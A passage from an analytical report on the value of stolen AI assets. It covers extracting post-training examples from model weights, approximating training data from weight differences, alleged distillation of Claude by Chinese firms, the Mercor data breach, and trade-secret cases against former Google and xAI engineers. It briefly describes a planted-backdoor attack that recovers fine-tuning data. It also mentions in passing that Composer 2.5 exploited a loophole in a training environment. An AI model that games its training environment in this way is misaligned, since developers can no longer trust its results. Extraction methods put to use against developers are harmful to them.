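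The model also reproduced some examples much more closely than others, especially those that appeared in several versions or resembled text from earlier stages of training. These are probably the examples that a thief could most easily find elsewhere.

### Training on the recovered examples

The more important test was whether the recovered examples work as training data. Barbero and colleagues collected about 930,000 of them, used Google's Gemini 2.5 to filter and tidy them, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on the result. They also fine-tuned the same base on the original examples, to check that they could reproduce the institute's own model from this stage. The scores are percentages:

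| Test | Institute's model | Original examples | Recovered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.1 | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 20.7 | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| IFEval, following instructions exactly | 65.6 | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 49.5 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 61.3 | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| PopQA, little-known facts | 23.6 | 25.3 | 24.9 |
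| TruthfulQA, avoiding common falsehoods | 48.6 | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 59.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 |

The first two models had the same training data but still differed by 2.5 points on TruthfulQA, so small gaps mean little. Training on the recovered examples gave scores 4 to 5 points higher than training on the originals on both school mathematics and truthfulness, but nearly 4 points lower on competition mathematics. The only large loss was 16 points on following instructions. The researchers suspect that OLMo 2 wrote too few examples of that kind, which fits the uneven recovery. The recovered examples were also shorter, totaling about 850 million tokens against 1.3 billion for the originals, which may have hurt the model on harder mathematics.

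The table lacks two comparisons that matter to a thief. It has no scores for the base model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much either set of examples added. They may have added very little on a test like MMLU, where DeepSeek's post-training hardly changed V3-Base's score. The table also has no scores for a model fine-tuned on ordinary public examples, such as the about six million that Prime Intellect used to build INTELLECT-3. Recovered examples are worth something to a thief only if they are better than what anyone can download.

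In the lay summary for the 2026 version of *Extracting alignment data in open models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, the researchers write that they used the leaked data to train "a brand-new AI model". That description is generous, because the new model started from OLMo 2's own pretrained base, so the test doesn't show how well the examples would work on another developer's base model.

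Recovered examples would help a thief with the next model but not with the stolen one. In principle, the thief could fine-tune a newer base model on them, which the holders of Miqu could not do because they lacked Mistral's data. Someone who stole only a base model would get none of these examples, because the model had not yet been post-trained. However, Barbero and colleagues note that developers increasingly mix such examples into earlier stages of training too.

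### Recovering reinforcement-learning problems

Some training questions can also be recovered after reinforcement learning, even though it rewards the model for good answers and doesn't train it to reproduce the questions. Barbero and colleagues tried the same approach on a 7-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero, the public reproduction of DeepSeek's method. The model sometimes wrote out a training question word for word, followed by its reasoning and the right answer. They also measured how likely the model was to produce each training question before and after reinforcement learning. Many questions became more likely, and for some the probability rose about a millionfold, from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

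They don't know why this happens. They do suggest a mechanism for a similar puzzle in supervised training, where developers usually calculate the error on the answer only, yet the model also learns the question. Let Q be the question, A the answer, θ the weights before a training step and θ′ the weights after it, and let η be the size of the step. To a first approximation,

log P(Q; θ′) ≈ log P(Q; θ) + η ∇log P(A | Q; θ) · ∇log P(Q; θ).

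The first gradient is the direction that makes the answer more likely, and the second is the direction that makes the question more likely. If the two point partly the same way, their product is positive, and training the model on the answer also makes the question more likely. Barbero and colleagues call this explanation speculation.

They then tested whether recovered problems are good enough for reinforcement learning. They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on Open-Reasoner-Zero's set of 57,000 problems, had the trained model generate 100,000 samples, and used Gemini 2.5 to remove the invalid, incomplete and incorrect ones. They then picked 57,000 of the rest at random and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. The two models did about equally well on four mathematics tests (AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench). The researchers call the results "comparable" in one place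 but say elsewhere that they recovered most of the performance, so there was probably a small loss.

This is an impressive result from a model with 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't show how much the original problems mattered. Hu and colleagues had collected theirs mostly from public sources, and nobody trained a third model on 57,000 other public problems for comparison. The filtering also mattered, because Gemini 2.5 is far stronger than the model that wrote the samples. Someone who stole the world's best model would have no stronger one to check its samples, so errors would be harder to remove from the most difficult problems, which a frontier developer would most want to keep secret.

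Reinforcement learning also leaves traces of what the model wrote during training. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models with up to 30 billion parameters on factual questions. They collected false statements that the models had made on the way to correct answers, then tested whether the models would later pick those statements from a list of options. The models picked them more often than before, by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for false statements about questions they had not trained on. The effect was almost as strong for statements that a model had immediately taken back. These traces are faint, and the researchers could look for them only because they had the models' original answers, so a thief with only the weights wouldn't know which statements to test.

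### Finding substitutes in public text

A thief may not need the original examples if the weights can help find good replacements. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin et al., 2025) assumes that an outsider has a model's weights from both before and after fine-tuning. Anyone can get both sets for DeepSeek-R1. The holders of Miqu could get the weights of its starting point, Llama 2, but the leaked files were quantized, which would make the comparison less precise.

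The outsider also has a large collection of public text. The finished model first labels each text, since the original answers are missing. Write θ₀ for the weights before fine-tuning, θ_f for the weights after it, and g(x) for the direction in which training on text x would move the weights. The method then looks for a set of texts, B, with the largest value of

Σ_{x in B} g(x) · (θ_f − θ₀).

Training on such a set pushes the starting model towards the finished one. Taking the texts with the highest individual scores worked worse than choosing at random, probably because those texts were nearly all alike. Morris and colleagues added texts one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the total. Because the direction of training changes as the model learns, they also repeated the calculation at artificial checkpoints on a straight line between the two sets of weights.

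They tested the method on GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019 with 355 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned to sort texts into categories. They chose 1,000 texts from a pool of Wikipedia passages, trained the starting model on them and measured the percentage it sorted correctly:

| Task | Random texts | Selected texts | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 65.6 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
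| Encyclopaedia entries, 14 types | 40.2 | 59.9 | 88.0 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55.2 | 63.8 | 80.9 |

Selection closed nearly two thirds of the gap on news but only a third on film reviews, for which Wikipedia is a poor source. The original dataset was ten times as large, which explains some of the remaining gap. Morris and colleagues also tried Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on plain documents. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. For the larger model, it was 3.31 after training on random texts, 2.30 with selected texts and 2.01 with the original data.

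The chosen documents were hardly closer in meaning to the originals than the random ones, so the method had found texts that trained the model well rather than recovering the lost data. The method could do more if the developer had used public data. When the researchers mixed the original examples into the pool, the results improved as the originals made up more of it. The outsider didn't need to know which optimiser the developer had used, because selection beat random choice for every combination of the three optimisers tested.

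This is much simpler than real post-training, because the outsider had the starting weights and the fine-tuning was a single short stage. A thief who took only a finished frontier model would not have the starting weights to subtract from it. If the model had been through several rounds of reinforcement learning, the difference between the two sets of weights would also mix the effects of every round.

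### Larger models

No published study seems to have repeated either experiment on a frontier-size model. Size itself shouldn't prevent it. Morris and colleagues point out that a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, while a fine-tuning dataset may take up less than one gigabyte.

The best evidence from a large model concerns pretraining text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested how much of various copyrighted books Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, could reproduce. The post-trained version reproduced little, but after fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels, it reproduced most of what the base version had memorised, even from books by other authors. Post-training had hidden the text without removing it. Whether the same is true of post-training data is unknown, but a model that reproduces no training data at first may still contain a good deal of it.

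*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports the highest recovery rate for fine-tuning data, up to 94.9% of the questions used to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model. The attack assumes that the maker of the base model planted a hidden instruction in it before the fine-tuning, and that the attacker knows the opening words of every question. The result is a warning to companies that train other people's weights on their own data. An ordinary thief would have no hidden instruction to use.

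Other methods describe the training in general terms without recovering any examples. *WARP* (2026) estimates the share of each type of text in a model's training data from its weights, with an average error of about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2-Small, both small, old models. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that a base model and its fine-tuned version give to each possible next token and lists the tokens that the fine-tuned version favours most, which can show what the fine-tuning was for. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent infers the purpose of the fine-tuning from differences in the two models' internal activity on random text. These methods suit a model fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. They are less useful on a frontier model, because a thief already knows that the developer trained it to write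 code and answer questions.

A language model that correctly names the dataset behind a set of weights may only have guessed a popular one, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns. Goel, Kim and colleagues write in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) that changes in weights are "not generally interpretable". They trained models to describe in words how fine-tuning had changed them, but only in two proof-of-concept settings.

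### The parts of the recipe that stay behind

Banerjee's view therefore needs a correction, because the weights and the recipe partly overlap. Someone with a finished checkpoint can recover a usable share of its supervised examples and, at least for mathematics, of its practice problems. Companies that train on answers from a rival's paid service probably pick up some of the rival's training examples in the same way.

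The overlap covers the data much better than the methods. Barbero and colleagues recovered questions and answers, but not the code that scored them, the settings, or the order of the stages. They did not try to recover OLMo 2's preference comparisons, which would probably be harder because each comparison includes an answer that training made less likely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious signature. Someone who stole the weights would get the benefit of the trick without learning how it worked. Weights also don't record the experiments that a developer abandoned. For example, DeepSeek's attempts to reward individual steps of reasoning left no trace in R1 because DeepSeek never used them to train it.

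The difference matters most for agents. A model trained to repair software might write out a repair task's description, but the thief would still lack the environment for it, including the fixes for loopholes like the one Composer 2.5 exploited. The stolen model could help write new tasks and tests, but someone would still have to check them. Recovered examples would therefore help the thief least with the parts of the recipe that took Cursor the longest to build.

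## Training material taken without the weights: the Claude campaigns and the Mercor breach

Barbero and colleagues recovered training examples from a model's weights. A rival can also collect training material from a developer without having its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers. A month later hackers broke into Mercor, a San Francisco company that makes training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Neither case involved an alleged theft of weights, so both bear on what training material is worth to a firm that already has a model.

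### Sixteen million exchanges

Developers often distil their own models, usually to make a smaller and cheaper version for customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled Claude in breach of its terms of service, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts asked for |
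|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading against rubrics, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use as an agent |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

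Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic says it has high confidence in these findings, but outsiders can't check them because it did not publish the underlying records. The totals cover only the activity Anthropic detected.

Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought a better teacher model was worth switching to, but switching takes so little effort that we can't tell how much it expected its own model to improve.

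### What a copier gets and what it needs

The simplest way to use the answers is as examples for supervised training. In DeepSeek's own tests, this improved a public base model more than reinforcement learning did. But DeepSeek had the complete reasoning behind its examples, which customers of a closed model often don't have.

The companies tried to get around this. DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. Reasoning that a model writes afterwards may leave out the false starts and corrections, so it is probably less useful for training than the original.

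Claude could also help with reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, copiers use its models to generate tens of thousands of different practice tasks. DeepSeek also used Claude as a scoring model, to grade answers against rubrics. This filled a gap in DeepSeek's published method, since a program can check a sum but can't grade a legal memo. As a stronger model, Claude is presumably also harder to fool than DeepSeek's own scoring models were.

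Like someone who recovers training examples from weights, the copier gets the data but not the methods, so it needs engineers who can design a post-training run. It also needs a capable base model, which the early imitators of ChatGPT lacked. Moonshot, which had pretrained a model with a trillion parameters, had both.

Anthropic adds that copying on this scale requires advanced chips, and concludes that American export controls on chips also limit distillation. Claude's answers are generated on Anthropic's machines, so the copier must need the chips mostly to train its own model on those answers. Anthropic has long supported export controls and so had a reason to stress this point, but it seems right. A group with Claude's answers and no cluster could do little more with them than Alpaca's makers did.

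The answers may be cheap. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens (both invented figures), the total of 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000. The real bill could be much higher, because agents send long files and histories with every request, or lower, because the companies reportedly shared subscriptions. Either way, it would probably be small compared with the $5.3 million that DeepSeek reported for pretraining V3-Base.

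### Six companies and three agencies

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the US government's own accusations on 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai alongside the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They say the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

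The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. They give no figures for the savings, but they list which models each company copied and for what purpose. Alibaba, for example, allegedly used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve software engineering and customer service dialogues. StepFun aimed to make its Step 4 model better at coding and at working as an agent. By mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

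Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published its documentation for Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had less than two months to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. That is almost certainly too little time to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so the data would have gone into the last stages of training.

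Other parts of the advisory are harder to accept as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of the twelve, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, came out after R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies describe. DeepSeek kept updating both R1 and V3 during 2025, so answers from the newer models may have gone into later versions, but they can't have contributed to the R1 that surprised the industry in January.

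The lists also mix different things. Moonshot's includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. The agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its own software development. That is ordinary use by a customer Anthropic didn't want.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data acquired by distillation. The correction might be modest if "true cost" means what DeepSeek paid, but it would be enormous if it means what American companies spent building the models that generated the answers, which DeepSeek never had to pay. The value of a theft depends on the gap between these two costs.

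### How much the companies gained

China rejected the accusations the next day. The Ministry of Commerce called them baseless, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said American developers have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. In AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, a foreign ministry spokeswoman credited China's progress to its own scientific and technological strength.

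DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer AP's questions, and Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, as The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reported. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objected that the US agencies had offered no evidence. Global Times is not neutral, but the agencies did publish their claims without the supporting data.

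The ministry is right that the technique is common. Prime Intellect, an American company, trained INTELLECT-3 partly on solutions generated by a version of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's licence permits this, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid what it accuses the Chinese companies of doing. When Anthropic first made its accusations, Fortune (2026) asked where misuse ends and normal industry practice begins. That distinction affects whether a company broke a contract, but not what a model learns from the training material.

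The accusers disagree about the size of the gain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memorandum that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he also said that copiers cannot reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In September, the security agencies described a considerably more valuable gain.

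DeepSeek is the weakest case for a large gain. Its 150,000 exchanges with Claude made up less than 1% of the total that Anthropic reported, and R1's third training stage alone used about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek may have taken more elsewhere. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and harvested its models' answers, according to Just Security, which concluded that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Harvested answers may well have improved R1's writing and general question answering, which R1-Zero did badly. They can't account for the reinforcement learning result, because Hu and colleagues got the same improvement on another base model without a teacher's answers.

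The case for a large gain is stronger for coding agents, where Anthropic counted the most traffic and where a developer without a teacher model has to build everything slowly. The companies also went to a lot of trouble to get the answers. But nobody has published a comparison of two versions of one of these models, trained with and without the American answers, which would settle the matter. Anthropic says only that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on copying.

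If the accusations are right, Cursor may have started from a checkpoint already trained on Claude's outputs. The agencies date Moonshot's campaign from mid-2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies name K2.5, but the Chinese recipes that seemed independent of American ones may partly come from American models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Texas that companies which distil American models "can never get ahead of us". He is probably right about companies that only copy, because they can't start until the American model is available, and they stay behind by at least the time it takes to collect its answers and train on them. But that lag may be only a few weeks, and a company that does its own reinforcement learning can continue from where the American model stopped.

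### Making the answers less useful

The answers pass through the developer's own service, so the developer can interfere with them, which it could not do with a stolen file. Anthropic looks for unusually repetitive prompts, such as tens of thousands of variations on a request for expert data analysis sent by hundreds of coordinated accounts. A single such request is harmless. Help Net Security lists other warning signs from the advisory, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their usage limits immediately.

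The agencies also recommend giving suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. A provider can shorten the reasoning, vary its style, reach the right conclusion by inconsistent routes or pass the requests to a weaker model. An honest customer who looks suspicious could then get bad service without knowing why. According to the agencies, copiers already test the quality of the answers to detect such measures. Lawfare doubted that the White House's April plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

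### The Mercor breach

The Mercor breach began with an attack on Trivy, a widely used security scanner. A group called TeamPCP attacked it and obtained the login details of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI services. In late March 2026 the group used them to publish two versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and access keys from any computer that installed them. The versions were online for about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

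Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have Mercor's data. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) passed on a report that the gang had used a stolen credential for Mercor's private network, but Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, wrote that it was not immediately clear how the gang had obtained the data.

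Reports of the breach often run together what Lapsus$ said it took and what Mercor's customers were afraid it had taken.

| Material | Basis for the claim | Use to a rival AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 939 GB of source code for Mercor's platform | Lapsus$, court filings | little, unless it includes customers' tasks |
| 211 GB database of users | Lapsus$, court filings | a list of experts to recruit |
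| About 3 TB of video interviews and identity documents | Lapsus$, court filings | almost none, though valuable for fraud |
| Internal messages and support tickets | samples that Lapsus$ posted | possible hints about customers' projects |
| Customers' datasets and details of secret projects | unconfirmed online reports | potentially high |
| Rules for selecting and labelling data, training strategies | customers' fears, as reported in the press | potentially high |

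The first three items add up to about 4.15 terabytes, which accounts for all four terabytes that Lapsus$ claimed and leaves no obvious room for a large collection of training data. Training specifications, however, take up little space. A hundred-page guide that tells reviewers how to score answers would be smaller than a few seconds of video. The breakdown therefore makes the theft of large datasets less likely but doesn't rule out the theft of instructions.

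The early accounts also differ on how much Lapsus$ claimed. The Record reported hundreds of gigabytes, not four terabytes. Mercor had not confirmed the amount or the authenticity of the leaked material, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, and Anthropic did not comment publicly. By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits and its forensic investigation was still running, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor strongly disputes the suits, which concern contractors' interview recordings, face data and screenshots.

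Three months after the breach, Mercor was telling investors that it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice the figure from the previous October. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers but had lost Meta. The remaining customers may have learned from the investigation that their secrets were safe, or they may have had no better supplier, so their staying doesn't prove that nothing important leaked. No public evidence has emerged that any rival developer bought or used the data.

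### Who makes expert data

Mercor's contractors include doctors, lawyers, engineers and bankers, whom AI developers need because automatic checks don't cover most professional work. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes one contractor, Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida. Her team writes tasks based on fictional cases. One asks a model to write the developmental history of a child who needs a special education plan, using a file containing interviews with the parent and the child, school records and a medical report. Another team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds further information for training. Kozak's team has 40 people, and she thinks hundreds work on the project.

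The result contains most of what a developer needs for post-training. The case file and the instruction make a practice task, and the reviewers' judgements can serve as preference data or help define a rubric. An RL environment for software uses a program and its tests instead.

Kozak earns as much in 20 hours at Mercor as in 40 hours at her school job. Across all its projects, Mercor pays contractors more than $1.5 million a day, according to Kannegieter in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. That comes to about $550 million a year, more than half of the $1 billion in annualised revenue that Kannegieter reports. At that rate, Mercor takes less than five hours to spend $294,000, the amount DeepSeek reported for R1's computation. The comparison is a little unfair, because Mercor serves many customers and DeepSeek's figure leaves out wages. It still shows that Kozak's kind of task costs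 far more than maths questions, for which the answers already exist.

The price of a single RL environment is harder to estimate, and it can't be worked out from the total paid to contractors. Costs must vary greatly, since software can generate tasks like Cursor's feature deletions, while a realistic file for a social worker takes several professionals' time. Companies that copy Claude avoid part of the expense by asking it to invent the tasks and grade the answers.

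Competing developers share suppliers because each needs many kinds of expert for short periods. A developer has little reason to recruit and check a thousand radiologists or tax lawyers for one project if another company already has them available. Mercor can move the same people from one customer to the next, and its range of experts grows with every project. Surge AI, Turing, Handshake and micro1 offer similar services, but a developer that wants the widest choice will often end up with the same supplier as its rivals.

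This means one break-in could expose material from several laboratories, however well each protects its own computers. Some of the material may also pass between customers without a break-in. The plaintiffs allege, for instance, that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies might own, and that it shared recordings of contractors' screens with clients.

### How quickly the material dates

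Practice tasks lose value as models improve, because a model learns nothing from a question it always gets right. Developers therefore have to order harder tasks for each generation of models. Preference data also loses value, since it records choices between answers that a newer model might no longer give.

Tasks that their owner has finished with could be almost as useful as new ones to a rival one generation behind. The rival's model gets some of them right and some wrong, which is when reinforcement learning works best. The leading developer would gain least from stealing a weaker rival's tasks, because its own model could already do most of them.

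Labelling rules probably last longer. A description of what makes a good medical history doesn't become wrong when models improve, although the developer may need to raise the standard. A rival that saw a developer's orders with Mercor would also learn which professions the developer is working on and where its models are weak. That information is valuable as long as the plans are secret, which may be only until the next model comes out.

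### What it is worth to a firm with its own model

Lapsus$ or whoever held the data allegedly offered it for $1 million, without exclusive rights. That is less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day. Kannegieter points out that if the files held a substantial share of Mercor's projects, the contractors' wages alone could be many times the asking price. The price may have been low because the seller didn't understand what it had, and buyers of stolen goods expect a discount. It would also make sense if the data were mostly video interviews and platform code. Banerjee guessed a price of $100 million or more for a frontier weight file, but nobody has tested either price.

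A stolen dataset saves a firm at most the time it would take to buy or make an equivalent. Hu and colleagues gathered their maths questions in weeks. Expert tasks take longer, perhaps several months for a large project, but a firm with money can order them. Even Chinese firms may soon have more suppliers to choose from. China has its own suppliers of specialised data, and Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and seek customers, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Mercor would not knowingly sell them another customer's tasks, but it could recruit the same sort of experts to write new ones.

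Kannegieter expects companies a little behind the frontier to want the Mercor data. They would benefit most, because they have base models, engineers and a cluster, and the stolen tasks would suit models slightly weaker than those of the original customers. One theft would probably save them weeks, or at most a few months if the data covered many professions in which they had no data of their own. Rules without data would save them less, because they would still have to pay experts to apply the rules.

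Copying a rival's answers can be worth more, because the copier can do it again with each new model. DeepSeek needed four months to match o1 while OpenAI kept its method secret, and Moonshot seems to have used Fable 5's answers in less than two months. Moonshot's K3 didn't have to equal Fable 5 to benefit from them, so the comparison supports only a rough guess that a strong follower saves a few months per generation. A leading developer would save much less. It might learn from a rival's answers in the few areas where the rival is better, but most of what it wants to know is beyond any existing model.

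The value of such a campaign also depends on continued access to Claude. If Anthropic had shut out every fraudulent account, Moonshot would have kept the data it had but received nothing from the next Claude model. A firm that stole a Claude model's weights could keep generating the same answers, practice tasks and grades from that model on its own hardware, without resellers or false accounts, and could read its reasoning in full. Anthropic could not detect this use or make the answers worse.

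## Know-how that moves with people, and whether a stolen model can replace it

Copied answers and stolen practice tasks are of little use without engineers who know what to do with them. Some of what those engineers know is in documents and code, which an employee can copy, and the rest goes with them when they leave the company. Two recent American court cases concern employees accused of taking such material, one from Google and the other from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the specialists RAND consulted thought recruitment, careless talk and other ways of getting information through people were highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill.

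### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on systems that link thousands of chips into one machine for training large models. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that spreads one training job across the machine.

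The know-how here concerned the cluster on which a developer runs its post-training recipe, not the recipe itself or the model weights. Prime Intellect and Ring-Zero's developers had a lot of trouble with this part of the work.

Ding wanted to use what he knew to start a business in China. His first partner there, Yuan Ye, asked him in August 2022 to tell colleagues about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that his knowledge would not be once he left, according to The Wire China's trial coverage. He then founded his own company, Zhisuan, which had two full-time employees and one part-timer. A Zhisuan slide from November 2023 proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

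Some potential employers and investors were unimpressed by this know-how. The Chinese company Meituan rejected Ding for a job because he had too little experience developing graphics processors. Another employer's technical staff thought Google's systems were so self-contained that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. In April 2023, after Ding had uploaded most of the documents, he and Yuan pitched to three well-known investment firms, and none invested. One, Sinovation Ventures, wanted a fuller explanation of how the system would work.

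Nobody showed at trial that the documents enabled anyone outside Google to build a working system. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them to anyone, or had opened them again after uploading them. The Justice Department says he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, but that does not show he built anything with them. Prosecutors alleged that the product video Ding sent to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, showed him explaining Google's technology. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria found that Ding never used the documents to build a product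 and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going.

The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Chhabria acquitted him of espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would. Chhabria wrote in his order that the evidence showed only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, 2026).

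On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The sentencing guidelines suggested zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The defence had argued for that range, saying that Google had lost nothing.

The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal and Ding against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities. It said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft, as quoted in Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Because of the "or", this doesn't establish that Zhisuan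 gained anything. MiraclePlus denies having invested in the company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, although The Wire China reports that Ding signed an investment agreement with MiraclePlus.

Ding's failure is limited evidence of what the documents were worth. FBI agents searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight to Beijing, so he never had the chance to work on them with a proper team. A large Chinese cloud company with its own chips and hundreds of engineers might have found the same pages very useful. Prosecutions also tend to miss more careful thieves, and Ding had advertised his Google experience from a stage.

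### xAI's former engineers

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had planned to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports the allegations that Li resigned three days after selling about $7 million of xAI shares and, when confronted, admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to cover his tracks. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that xAI accused him of stealing its "entire code base". If that is true, he took far more of a model's recipe than anyone in the earlier cases, and the model was near the frontier.

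A judge issued a temporary restraining order against Li in September 2025. The FBI was also investigating him, so anything he handed over in the civil suit could be used against him in a criminal case. There seems to be no public ruling yet on what he took.

xAI also sued OpenAI, and this suit failed. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed it in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI had not alleged that these people used any stolen secrets in their new jobs. It tried again with a revised complaint, and on 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters'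 *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

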